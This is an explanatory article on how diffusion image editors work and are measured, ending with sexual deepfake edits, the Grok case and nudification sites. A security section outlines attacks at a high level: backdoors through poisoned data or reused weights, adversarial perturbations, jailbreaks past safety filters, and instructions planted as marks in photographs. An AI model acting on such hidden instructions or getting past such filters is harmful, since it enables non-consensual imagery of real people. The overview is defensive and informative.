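# Security and control of diffusion models in image editing, upscaling and object detection

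## How diffusion models generate an image and follow instructions

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates data, most often pictures, by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The idea comes from non-equilibrium thermodynamics and was some years old when *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) first showed that it could produce good pictures. Its samples sometimes beat the published results of rival methods. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, the best-known text-to-image systems of the next few years, all build on diffusion.

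People now also use diffusion models to edit photographs, enlarge low-resolution ones and, in a smaller line of research, find objects in them. Control and security both depend on how the model works. In all these uses, control means that the output follows the request and leaves everything else unchanged. Security concerns what someone who wants a harmful result can get out of the model or do to it.

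### Adding noise and learning to remove it

To train the model, a developer takes clean images and spoils them by a fixed formula. Ho and colleagues first rescale each pixel value from the usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of −1 to 1. They then mix it with a random number:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean pixel, ε is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and t is the step, from 1 to 1,000. The quantity ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") sets how much of the original remains, and it falls from near 1 towards 0 as t increases.

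A bright pixel might have x_0 = 0.8, roughly 230 on the 0–255 scale. At a step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, the pixel is multiplied by √0.25 = 0.5 and the noise ε by √0.75 ≈ 0.866, so the noisy pixel is 0.4 + 0.866ε. If the random draw ε is 0.5, the result is 0.833 and the pixel looks almost unchanged. A draw of −1 gives −0.466, a dark grey. With the noise schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, ᾱ_t reaches 0.25 at about step 370, and by step 1,000 the pixel's original value contributes only about 0.005 to the result.

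A neural network, written ε_θ, receives the whole noisy image together with the step number and predicts the noise in it. The training loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

If the real draw for the example pixel was 0.5 and the network predicts 0.6, that pixel adds 0.01 to the loss. The developer adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total loss over many images, steps and draws. The full mathematical derivation gives each step its own weight in the loss, but Ho and colleagues dropped the weights so that the network concentrates on the harder, noisier cases. On a standard set of small images, this change lowered their Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so a lower score is better.

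Generation runs the other way. The program fills an image with pure noise and repeats one update a thousand times, from t = 1,000 down to 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

The number α_t applies to a single step, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to step t. Around step 370, the update removes only about one hundredth of the predicted noise. It then adds a little fresh noise, σ_t · z, except at the last step.

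Solving the first formula for x_0 in a single step at high noise would produce a blur, because a vast number of pictures fit the same input and a network that minimises squared error predicts something like their average. Small steps let an early, vague choice (a face here, sky there) narrow the later ones. Since the starting noise is random, the same request also gives a different picture each time, so a developer who has inspected one harmless output knows little about the next.

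### Latents and flow matching

Running this procedure on every pixel takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor of the time. In the paper's method, an encoder first compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. The diffusion model adds and removes noise in the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels in one pass. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers. An encoder that shrinks each side eightfold and keeps 16 values per position, a common choice, reduces this to 65,536.

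The compression loses some detail. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a generator and editor that shrinks each side of an image sixteenfold and keeps 64 values per position. This stores the same 65,536 numbers in a quarter as many positions, which reduces the computation needed for training. The team compared images before and after encoding and decoding, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means a more faithful copy. The new encoder equalled the previous one on ordinary photographs, at 33.42, but on images full of text it scored 32.81 against its predecessor's 36.63. An editor that passes a whole photograph through such an encoder can therefore alter small lettering that the user did not ask it to change.

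Many leading systems have since moved to a variant called flow matching (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains the network to predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy sample should move to become an image. The image editor *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) mixes the clean image x and the noise ε along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, with t running from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise), so the velocity to learn is ε − x. If a clean value is 0.8 and its noise is 0.5, the velocity is −0.3 at every t, and generation follows it backwards from noise to image. Classic diffusion is a special case with curved paths, which can overshoot the target and double back. On small ImageNet pictures, Lipman and colleagues needed 122 network evaluations per image with straight paths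 and 262 with a standard diffusion objective, and the straight paths also gave a better FID. People still commonly call these systems diffusion models because generation starts with noise and removes it in steps.

Developers cut the number of steps further by distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to reproduce the results of a slow "teacher". Batifol and colleagues write that a flow model usually needs 50 to 250 evaluations, and report that their distilled editor makes a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in three to five seconds. The Qwen Team reduced 40 steps to 4 and reports similar quality in its own comparison. Faster generation also makes it easier to try a forbidden request several hundred times.

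### Conditioning and the guidance scale

The model described so far produces a plausible image, but controlling what the image shows requires conditioning, which is extra input that guides the model. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts ten kinds of conditioning in the editing literature, including text, masks, reference images, sketches, poses and audio. For text, a separate encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, layers called cross-attention compute how much weight each vector should have at every position in the image, so that in "a red car on a road", "red" affects the car and not the road. Newer models tend to put text and image into one sequence and let every part influence every other. Batifol and colleagues append the photograph to be edited to that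 sequence.

The model may receive a different instruction from the one the user typed. The Qwen Team place a language model before the image generator to rewrite short requests as detailed ones. This usually helps, but it adds another component whose behaviour needs checking.

Conditioning alone tends to have a weak effect. The standard way to strengthen it is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the developer deletes the conditioning from a fraction of the examples, often a tenth, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the program runs the network twice and combines the predictions:

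ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t, ∅)

Here c is the conditioning, ∅ stands for no conditioning, and w is the guidance scale. The formula moves the prediction made with the prompt further from the one made without it. If the network predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without, the result at w = 0 is 0.5, which is plain conditioning. At w = 2 it is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, well above both predictions. Some programs replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt", a description of what the user does not want, and the same subtraction then pushes the image away from it.

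Stronger guidance costs variety because it roughly multiplies the probability of each image by p(c|x)^w, where p(c|x) is the probability that an image x belongs to the prompt c. Imagine two pictures of a sled dog. One is a textbook portrait with p(c|x) = 0.9, the other shows a dog half hidden by snow with p(c|x) = 0.6. At w = 1 guidance favours the portrait by a factor of 1.5, at w = 4 by a factor of 5. The odd but perfectly real pictures drop out. Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, with FID and with the Inception score, which rises when a classifier easily recognises what the pictures show:

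| Guidance scale w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores. As guidance increases further, the pictures become easier to recognise but, as a collection, less like real photographs. Ho and Salimans also saw saturated colours at w = 3, and Batifol and colleagues mention over-saturation as a known side effect. Ho and Salimans warn that the loss of variety may do harm where some groups are already rare in the data.

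Published values of w follow two conventions, so they are not always directly comparable. Huang and colleagues write the formula as w · ε_θ(x_t, c) + (1 − w) · ε_θ(x_t, ∅), so that 1 means no guidance, and they give 1 to 7.5 as the typical range. Their 7.5 equals 6.5 in the table above. Guidance makes images that match the prompt more likely, but no value of w guarantees a match, and the procedure does not check the finished image against the prompt.

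### What the three tasks take in and return

An image-editing model takes an image and a text instruction and returns a new image. Batifol and colleagues write this as p(x | y, c), the probability of an output x given an input image y and a text c. If y is empty, the same network generates an image from the text alone. An edit must carry out the instruction and leave the other regions unchanged. These goals conflict, and the Qwen Team uses a separate training reward for each.

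Upscaling turns a small image into a larger one. If each side grows fourfold, the output has sixteen pixels for every pixel of the input, and the model has to supply most of the detail from what it learned in training. Many different large images shrink to the same small one. A diffusion upscaler generates one of them, and different starting noise can produce another.

An object detector takes an image and returns, for each object, a box given by four numbers and a class name such as "car" or "pedestrian". A diffusion-based detector starts with random boxes and denoises their coordinates instead of pixels. Mistakes are easier to count in object detection than in image editing, because a box is either on the pedestrian or not, while an edited picture can be good in many ways.

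Some companies do not disclose the architecture of their hosted editors, which run only on the company's own servers. Shirvani observes that large developers now release image models mainly as products and share fewer technical details. A few of these editors may not be diffusion models, since Batifol and colleagues mention competing editors within large multimodal systems, which build an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text. Findings about open diffusion models therefore might not apply to hosted editors.

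### Errors, attacks and the points where harm enters

An error is an outcome nobody intended, such as an upscaler turning a blurred 3 on a number plate into an 8. In an attack or misuse, someone seeks the outcome, for example by doctoring the blurred image so that the 8 appears or by asking an editor for a false picture. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to diffusion models, lists bias and hallucination alongside deliberate attacks. Errors and attacks can produce identical images, but showing that each is rare requires different evidence. An average error rate over ordinary photographs does not measure how often attacks succeed, because attackers look for the unusual inputs that make the model fail. When the user's request is itself harmful, a more capable model makes the harm worse.

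Harm can enter through the training data, the downloaded weights, the input image, the instruction or the output. Training data shapes what a model can depict, and someone who slips altered examples into it may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. The Qwen Team remove sexual and other inappropriate images in the first of their six data stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available information from the internet among its training sources, which is too large a source for any developer to vouch for every picture.

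A model built on downloaded weights inherits whatever they contain, including any flaws. *S1-Omni-Image*, a model for scientific images, takes its image generator from the public weights of Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 (*S1-Omni-Image*, 2026). Such reuse is common and saves a great deal of computing, but Wei and colleagues name third-party models as one route for backdoors.

The remaining points apply when somebody uses the model. An input image can carry an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the model fail. A jailbreak uses a carefully worded instruction or an altered image to get a prohibited request past a safety filter. The output causes harm when someone passes it off as a real photograph or relies on a detail that the model made up. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI checks the text request, the input image and the finished picture, but such checks cannot repair the data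 or the weights.

How much an attacker can do depends mainly on their access to the model. Wei and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has the model's parameters and code, grey-box when the attacker can also read the intermediate, half-denoised results, and black-box when the attacker sees only the final images. An attacker with the parameters can calculate exactly how each change to an input pixel affects the output, remove any filter around the model, retrain it, and try again as often as they like without being observed. An attacker who can only send requests has to learn by trial and error, and the company running the model can log the attempts, refuse them or close the account.

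Safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download, therefore have to be built into the weights to have much effect. Batifol and colleagues used filtering and adversarial training to keep FLUX.1 Kontext from producing non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, although further training by someone who holds the weights may weaken such measures. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of access by computing a perturbation on an open-weight model and sending the altered image to a hosted one, in the hope that both react alike. A photographer who adds protective noise to a picture before publishing it must likewise hope that the noise works on whichever editor a stranger uses.

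## How image editors change a photograph and keep the rest fixed

A text-to-image model given the prompt "a woman in a red coat" generates some woman on some street. Someone editing a photograph of a woman in a grey coat wants to make the coat red and keep the same woman and street. Changing one word of the prompt is not enough, even if the program reuses the same starting noise. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape. An editing program therefore has to use the photograph itself during denoising, and the main methods differ in how much of it they use and what they lose.

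### Partial noising

The simplest method adds noise to the photograph but stops before the picture disappears. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) lets a user paint crude strokes on a picture, adds noise up to a chosen time t₀, and denoises from there. Raising t₀ preserves less of the input, from all of it at t₀ = 0 to none at t₀ = 1. The noise hides the rough edges of the strokes and the denoising fills in plausible texture, so a red scribble over the coat becomes red cloth. With a text-conditioned model, a prompt can steer the same procedure without any painting.

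Meng and colleagues found that values of t₀ from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, this multiplies the original pixel value by about 0.63 at t₀ = 0.3 and 0.16 at t₀ = 0.6. More noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the input.

A single noise setting applies to the whole picture. The coat's colour is a broad feature that survives light noise, so changing it from grey to red with a prompt alone takes heavy noise, which also wipes out the face. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) compared their editor with SDEdit and found that SDEdit had difficulty preserving identity and isolating single objects, especially when the change was large.

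### Inversion and attention control

Random noise destroys detail for good. Inversion instead looks for the particular noise from which the model would have generated this photograph. It relies on DDIM, a way of sampling that adds no fresh noise between steps, so that the same starting noise always leads to the same picture and the path can, in principle, run backwards. Huang and colleagues give the backward step for a latent z:

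z_t = √ᾱ_t · (z_{t−1} − √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √ᾱ_{t−1} + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)

The formula for z_t cannot be evaluated directly, because the network on its right-hand side needs z_t as input. DDIM inversion feeds the network z_{t−1} instead, on the assumption that neighbouring steps are nearly equal.

Each substitution introduces only a small error. If ᾱ falls from 0.50 to 0.48 in one step and the predicted noise is off by 0.05, the latent moves by about 0.0014. Guidance introduces a much larger error. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without, and the program inverts the photograph using the plain 0.5. If it then edits with a guidance scale of 7.5 (in the convention where 1 means no guidance), the prediction becomes 1.8, and the return path departs from the recorded one by about 0.037 in a single step. After dozens of steps, the program no longer recovers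 the woman's face. Hertz and colleagues found in practice that less guidance improved the reconstruction but made significant edits harder.

Null-text inversion, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Image Editing with Diffusion Models*, first inverts the photograph without guidance and records every intermediate latent. It then adjusts the vectors that represent the empty prompt, step by step, until the guided denoising path is close to the recorded one.

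A good starting noise still does not hold the layout in place once the prompt changes. For this, Hertz and colleagues use the cross-attention layers, where M_ij is the weight of word j at position i of the image:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q comes from the image, K from the text, and d is the length of the vectors. Together, the weights for the word "coat" form a rough map of where the coat is. Prompt-to-Prompt runs the old and new prompts from the same noise, and at each step it replaces the new run's maps with those from the old run. If the prompt changes from "grey coat" to "red coat", the map for "grey" is used for "red", so the coat keeps its place and outline. The user can also multiply one word's map by a factor between −2 and 2, for example to make the coat more or less red.

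Composition forms early in denoising, so the program can stop using the maps partway through. If it uses them to the end, they may preserve too much of the original image. In one test, the program was asked to replace a bicycle with a car and returned a bicycle. The maps are also coarse, which limits precise local edits, and the method cannot move an object across the picture.

Ju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Inversion*, measured how well these pieces work together. They collected 700 images, hand-drew a mask of the area each edit should change, and compared everything outside the mask with the original. Their method reconstructs the photograph in one pass and makes the edit in another, adding the recorded inversion error back only to the reconstruction. All three rows below use Prompt-to-Prompt for the edit. CLIP similarity measures how well the edited region matches the text.

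| Inversion method | Background PSNR (higher is better) | CLIP similarity of the edited region (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 17.87 | 22.44 |
| Null-text inversion | 27.03 | 21.86 |
| Direct Inversion | 27.22 | 22.10 |

The background errors behind these scores correspond to roughly 38 brightness levels out of 255 for DDIM inversion and 15 for Direct Inversion, which is still visible in places. Null-text inversion also took 148 seconds per image, against 28 for Direct Inversion. When Ju and colleagues corrected the editing pass as well, they preserved the background even better, raising its score to 27.66, but weakened the edit, lowering the score for matching the text to 20.27.

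### Masks, inpainting and spatial conditioning

An editor may not need attention maps to find the coat if the user can point it out. In inpainting, the user paints a mask over the coat and the model regenerates only that part. A common procedure is to replace the area outside the mask at every step with the original photograph, noised to the matching level, so the new content has to fit its surroundings. Developers also train models specifically for inpainting and give them the mask and the rest of the picture as extra inputs.

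Inpainting hides the masked part of a photograph from the model. If a user masks a coat to make it red, the model can't see the coat's buttons, folds or cut, so it may produce a different coat in red. Hertz and colleagues say this loss of structure makes inpainting a poor way to change only an object's texture. The mask also blocks changes outside it that should follow from the edit, such as a change to the coat's reflection in a shop window.

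In a latent model the mask is inexact, because one latent position covers a block of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 pixels and the decoder rebuilds the whole picture, including the part outside the mask. To keep that part identical, the program has to paste the original pixels back, which can leave a seam if the lighting has shifted. Newer methods find the region to edit themselves. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) derives it from the model's internal signals and restores the latents outside it at only three points in the denoising, to constrain the model less. The method reduced unintended changes on a benchmark of object edits.

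ControlNet adds spatial conditioning, such as an edge map, a depth map or a stick figure of a pose. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced it as an addition to Stable Diffusion. ControlNet locks the original network and trains a copy of its encoding half, which receives the conditioning input. The copy's results enter the original through "zero convolutions", layers that multiply each value by a weight and add a constant, both of which start at zero. At the start of training, the copy does not change the model's output. Its influence grows only as training moves the weights away from zero.

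An edge map of the photograph preserves the outline of the coat and the woman's pose. It contains no colour and little detail of her face, so ControlNet alone generates a different woman in the same pose. Each kind of map also needs its own trained ControlNet, a requirement that *OmniControlNet* (2024) was designed to remove.

### Training a model to follow edit instructions

Brooks and colleagues removed the need for inversion, masks and full descriptions by training a model directly on edits. This required hundreds of thousands of before-and-after pictures with instructions, and because no such dataset existed, they generated one. They wrote 700 examples by hand, each with a caption, an instruction and a new caption, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them to produce more, for a total of 454,445. One example pairs the caption "photograph of a girl riding a horse" with the instruction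 "have her ride a dragon". Stable Diffusion turned the captions into pictures, and Prompt-to-Prompt kept the two pictures in each pair similar. They made 100 pairs of pictures for every pair of captions and filtered out those in which the change in the image did not match the change in the text.

The resulting editor receives the noisy latent, the latent of the original photograph and the instruction. It has two guidance scales, s_I for the photograph and s_T for the text:

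ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, ∅) + s_I · [ε_θ(z_t, c_I, ∅) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, ∅)] + s_T · [ε_θ(z_t, c_I, c_T) − ε_θ(z_t, c_I, ∅)]

Here c_I is the photograph, c_T is the instruction and ∅ marks an input left out. The program runs the network three times per step. The first bracket is the change in the prediction when the photograph is added, and the second is the further change when the instruction is added too.

Take "make the coat red" and one latent value on the coat. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 with neither input, 0.50 with the photograph and 0.40 with both. The photograph pushes the value up by 0.30, towards the grey coat, and the instruction pushes it down by 0.10, towards red. On the woman's face the instruction should do nothing, but suppose it leaks a little and the third prediction is 0.48 instead of 0.50. The formula then gives:

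| Settings | Value on the coat | Value on the face |
|---|---|---|
| s_I = 1.5, s_T = 7.5 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| s_I = 1.5, s_T = 10 | −0.35 | 0.45 |
| s_I = 2, s_T = 7.5 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Raising the text scale to 10 makes the coat redder, but it also increases the leak on the face from 0.15 to 0.20. This leak gives the skin, hair and the wall behind a red tint. Raising the image scale to 2 keeps the whole picture closer to the original photograph, which partly undoes the edit to the coat and may leave it a dull brown. Both scales apply to the whole picture, so no setting can hold the face fixed while letting the coat change freely. *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023) describes the same trade-off and identifies over-editing as the risk of a high text scale.

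Brooks and colleagues got their best results with s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5, and adjusted both for each picture. With a low image scale, an edit can change the subject as well as lose fine detail. When *SynCDR* (2024) used the editor to turn bird photographs into paintings, an image scale of 1 sometimes produced a different kind of bird.

The editor also has failures that changing the scale does not fix. It could not change the viewpoint, had difficulty swapping two objects, and sometimes altered more than the object named in the instruction. Its training pictures came from other models, and it inherited their biases. For example, it linked profession with gender when instructed to make people look like doctors or flight attendants.

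### Editors in current use

InstructPix2Pix stacks the photograph onto the noisy latent, position by position. FLUX.1 Kontext instead appends the photograph's patches, called tokens, to those of the picture it is generating, so every part of the output can draw on every part of the source. This lets a face reappear in another place or at another size, which is difficult with position-by-position stacking. But the model learned to copy patches through training, and its design does not force any of them to stay the same.

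Qwen-Image-Edit processes the photograph in two ways. A vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, processes the photograph with the instruction and passes on what is in the scene and what should change. An image encoder separately supplies the latent, which carries texture and fine appearance. The vision-language model helps with requests such as "the coat of the woman on the left", but if it misinterprets the request, the edit can be well executed but applied to the wrong person.

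Version 2511 came out in December 2025. It has 20 billion parameters, according to *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026). *PaintBench* also describes FLUX.2-dev, which has 32 billion parameters, and FLUX.2 Klein, a distilled 9-billion-parameter relative built to respond in under a second. Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, both from 2026, are closed systems that each produce text and images from a single model. Other recent releases include Qwen-Image-2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5.

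It is often hard to describe in words exactly where something should go. Wang and colleagues list other kinds of instruction, such as a control image, a dragged point, or a pair of before-and-after pictures from which the model infers the edit. Some current editors also accept arrows and marks that the user draws on the photograph. These marks are ordinary pixels, so nothing in the input distinguishes an arrow meant as an instruction from an arrow on a road sign. A stranger who supplies the photograph may therefore be able to put an instruction in it.

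### Measuring control

Researchers usually score image edits on instruction following, preservation and identity. For instruction following, they use a vision-language model to compare the pictures before and after the edit and check whether the requested change was made. For preservation, they compare the area outside the target with the original, either pixel by pixel (PSNR) or through the features of a neural network (LPIPS, where lower is better). For identity, they compare numerical descriptions of a face or an object before and after the edit. They need separate tests to measure whether an editor refuses harmful instructions.

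An editor that returns the photograph untouched preserves it perfectly, so preservation scores have to be read alongside scores for the edit itself. On 497 single edits, *SR-Edit* (2026) reports a judge's score of 2.69 and a PSNR of 16.58 for InstructPix2Pix, compared with 3.84 and 14.92 for the newer Qwen-Image-Edit 2511. If the PSNR comparison includes the edited area, a successful edit lowers the score. The judges are also fallible. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the automatic judge built for ImgEdit, a widely used benchmark, agrees with people only about 70% of the time.

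Xu and colleagues avoid judges by setting tasks with exactly one right answer, such as moving a shape 50 pixels to the right or giving a triangle a stated colour. Software draws the scenes from simple shapes, 1,920 in all, and computes the correct result. The score for a picture is:

score = correctly edited pixels / (all pixels that should change + pixels wrongly changed elsewhere)

Suppose the coloured triangle covers 10,000 pixels. An editor colours 8,000 of them correctly but also visibly alters 30,000 pixels of background. It scores 8,000 / 40,000, or 20%, although most people would say that it had done the job. The final score averages over eleven levels of colour tolerance, from an exact match to a difference that anyone would notice. Results for six of the eleven editors, in per cent:

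| Editor | All 20 tasks | Removing a shape | Recolouring a shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 17.1 | 45.8 | 30.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 16.3 | 50.6 | 29.0 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 6.7 | 31.7 | 6.8 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.6 | 21.1 | 5.0 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext-dev | 3.9 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Much of the loss comes from editors changing too many pixels. When the target was smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, the typical edit altered 50 to 1,400 times as many pixels as it should have, depending on the editor. For targets of at least 256 by 256 pixels, it altered 1 to 8 times as many. Small edits, such as correcting one digit, are therefore the most likely to disturb something else in the photograph.

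The test is harsher than everyday use. The scenes are flat synthetic shapes, and a small target drawn slightly out of place can score almost nothing. Still, the ranking was very similar in a second test on charts. On scenes with standard colours, Nano Banana 2 kept the exact original values of only 13.6% of the pixels it should have left unchanged. With unusual colours, it kept only 0.9%, though many of the differences in both cases are too small to see.

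### Drift over repeated edits

The small differences arise because most editors regenerate the whole picture. The program encodes the photograph, generates a complete new latent and decodes it, so the brick wall behind the woman is a close copy of the original. Encoding and decoding change the picture slightly even without an edit. With the Qwen Team's newest encoder, the error on ordinary photographs is about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Regenerating the picture may also remove a hidden watermark.

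People usually make several edits, each starting from the last output. In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) show FLUX.2 Klein losing fur texture and developing a strong colour shift over fifteen turns, ten of which used only the instruction "keep the image as is". To measure the effect, they built 252 chains of ten local edits on real photographs and chose one or two "anchor" objects in each that no instruction could mention. After the tenth edit, they compared the anchors and the background with the original photograph.

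They also trained a more stable version. During training, the editor makes ten successive edits to its own outputs, including any errors. A fixed teacher model receives the clean original and all the instructions so far as one combined request, and its predictions guide the editor's result back towards an undamaged picture. The training took about 4.4 hours on one graphics processor.

| After ten edits | FLUX.2 Klein | With the added training |
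|---|---|---|
| Consistency, judge's score from 1 to 5 | 3.03 | 3.85 |
| Distance on anchor objects (lower is better) | 0.314 | 0.203 |
| Distance on background (LPIPS, lower is better) | 0.351 | 0.254 |
| Instruction following, judge's score from 1 to 5 | 3.31 | 3.38 |

The retrained editor followed instructions about as well as before, so its stability did not come from skipping edits. But the background distance of 0.254 is still well above zero.

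Simpler remedies also have drawbacks. Dorfman and colleagues tried giving the editor the original photograph at every turn. Consistency rose to 4.08, but instruction following fell to 2.80 because the editor undid earlier edits. For example, a stool it had painted yellow turned blue again three turns later. Another approach resets every pixel that changed only slightly. It did about as well on the anchor objects, but left pale, blocky patches on a wall after a series of removals.

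Over repeated edits, faces and positions can drift as well as textures. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows a chef over ten successive edits by a model trained without the component meant to preserve content the user didn't ask to change. The model followed the requests throughout, but the chef's appearance began to shift at the first edit and was substantially different by the tenth. In another series, an aircraft slowly changed position and direction. Each image may look convincing next to the previous one, so a user who checks only the latest edit can end up with a picture of a different person.

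Automatic scores can miss this too. *Agent Banana* (2026) found that for several editors, the PSNR of areas meant to stay unedited rose from turn to turn while faithfulness to the original declined. It suggests that repeated regeneration moves the background towards textures the model tends to produce, which leaves less to change in later turns. *MTEdit* (2026), which tests chains of up to eight edits, therefore scores instruction following against the picture just before each edit, and consistency against the first photograph together with all the instructions given since.

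How much an image drifts over repeated edits depends on what has to be preserved. Dorfman and colleagues note that existing editors can maintain quality over long sequences when every edit replaces both the subject and the background, because little old content remains to be damaged. Their retrained editor still makes a different kind of mistake; for example, when told to make a hiker smile, it produced the smile but also removed the sunglasses that an earlier instruction had added.

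## Sexual and deceptive edits of real photographs

Malicious edits become more convincing as editors get better at preserving faces and surroundings. A text-to-image model asked for a naked woman generates somebody who does not exist, but an editor given a snapshot of a colleague in a garden can remove her clothes and leave her face and the garden unchanged. People who know her can recognise her face, and some may also recognise the garden.

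The model fills in the clothed area of such a picture using what it learned from other images, so the result doesn't show the real person's body. Viewers can't see this, and the picture is harmful regardless. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarises testimony that three women gave to a Minnesota legislative committee in February 2026. They said that the same man, whom they had known and trusted, had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. Another, who had never taken a nude photograph, missed two months of work, spent her savings and went into debt while recovering and helping to find the other victims.

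Forgers once needed time and some skill with editing software, but an editor that follows instructions needs only one photograph and a sentence describing the change. Someone who has never taken an intimate picture can therefore still be a target of sexual edits, because people can hardly avoid being photographed.

### The Grok case

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit pictures on the site and post the results with one click. Users could also reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it. Many asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or underwear, and the results appeared publicly under the original post. xAI's earlier image model, Aurora, generated pictures piece by piece rather than by diffusion, but this abuse is possible with any editor that follows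 such instructions and keeps the person recognizable.

The most quoted figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. About 65% of the sample counted as photorealistic and sexualised, which scales up to 3 million. The sample contained 101 images that appeared to show children, and multiplying by 230 to scale up to all the images gives about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

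The group's criteria for counting images matter more than the sampling error. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear, and it did not examine the prompts. The 3 million images therefore include both edits of real photographs and pictures generated from text alone, and some of the people shown may have requested the edits themselves. *The New York Times* separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Both figures indicate abuse on a very large scale, but neither is a count of victims.

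xAI's own figures come from its records. In its lawsuit against Minnesota, the company stated that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, and that there had been 244 arrests. These numbers are firmer, but they measure what the company noticed, and a report is not a conviction.

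On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, who could still use them for abuse. Five days later it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers, and that it would block such requests in its other products in countries where they were illegal. Grok's screening, the kind of safeguard that hosted editors rely on, still failed in February, when Reuters reporters obtained sexualised edits.

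Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January. The European Commission opened its own proceedings on 26 January. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, five children have brought a class action alleging that Grok users turned their photographs into sexual abuse material, two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters, and a British member of parliament has sued over fakes of herself. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. xAI has also sued users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

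### Nudification services and the sites that publish their output

Unlike Grok, a general product that people misused, a nudification service is a website or app whose main purpose is to make a clothed person look naked. When San Francisco sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024, the city's investigation found that the sites had received 200 million visits in six months, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. That is about 2 million visits per site per month. The figure shows demand rather than the number of people harmed, because a visit does not necessarily produce an image and one user may visit many times.

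By June 2025, San Francisco had shut down ten websites that created nonconsensual deepfake pornography. One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such websites, the City Attorney announced in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

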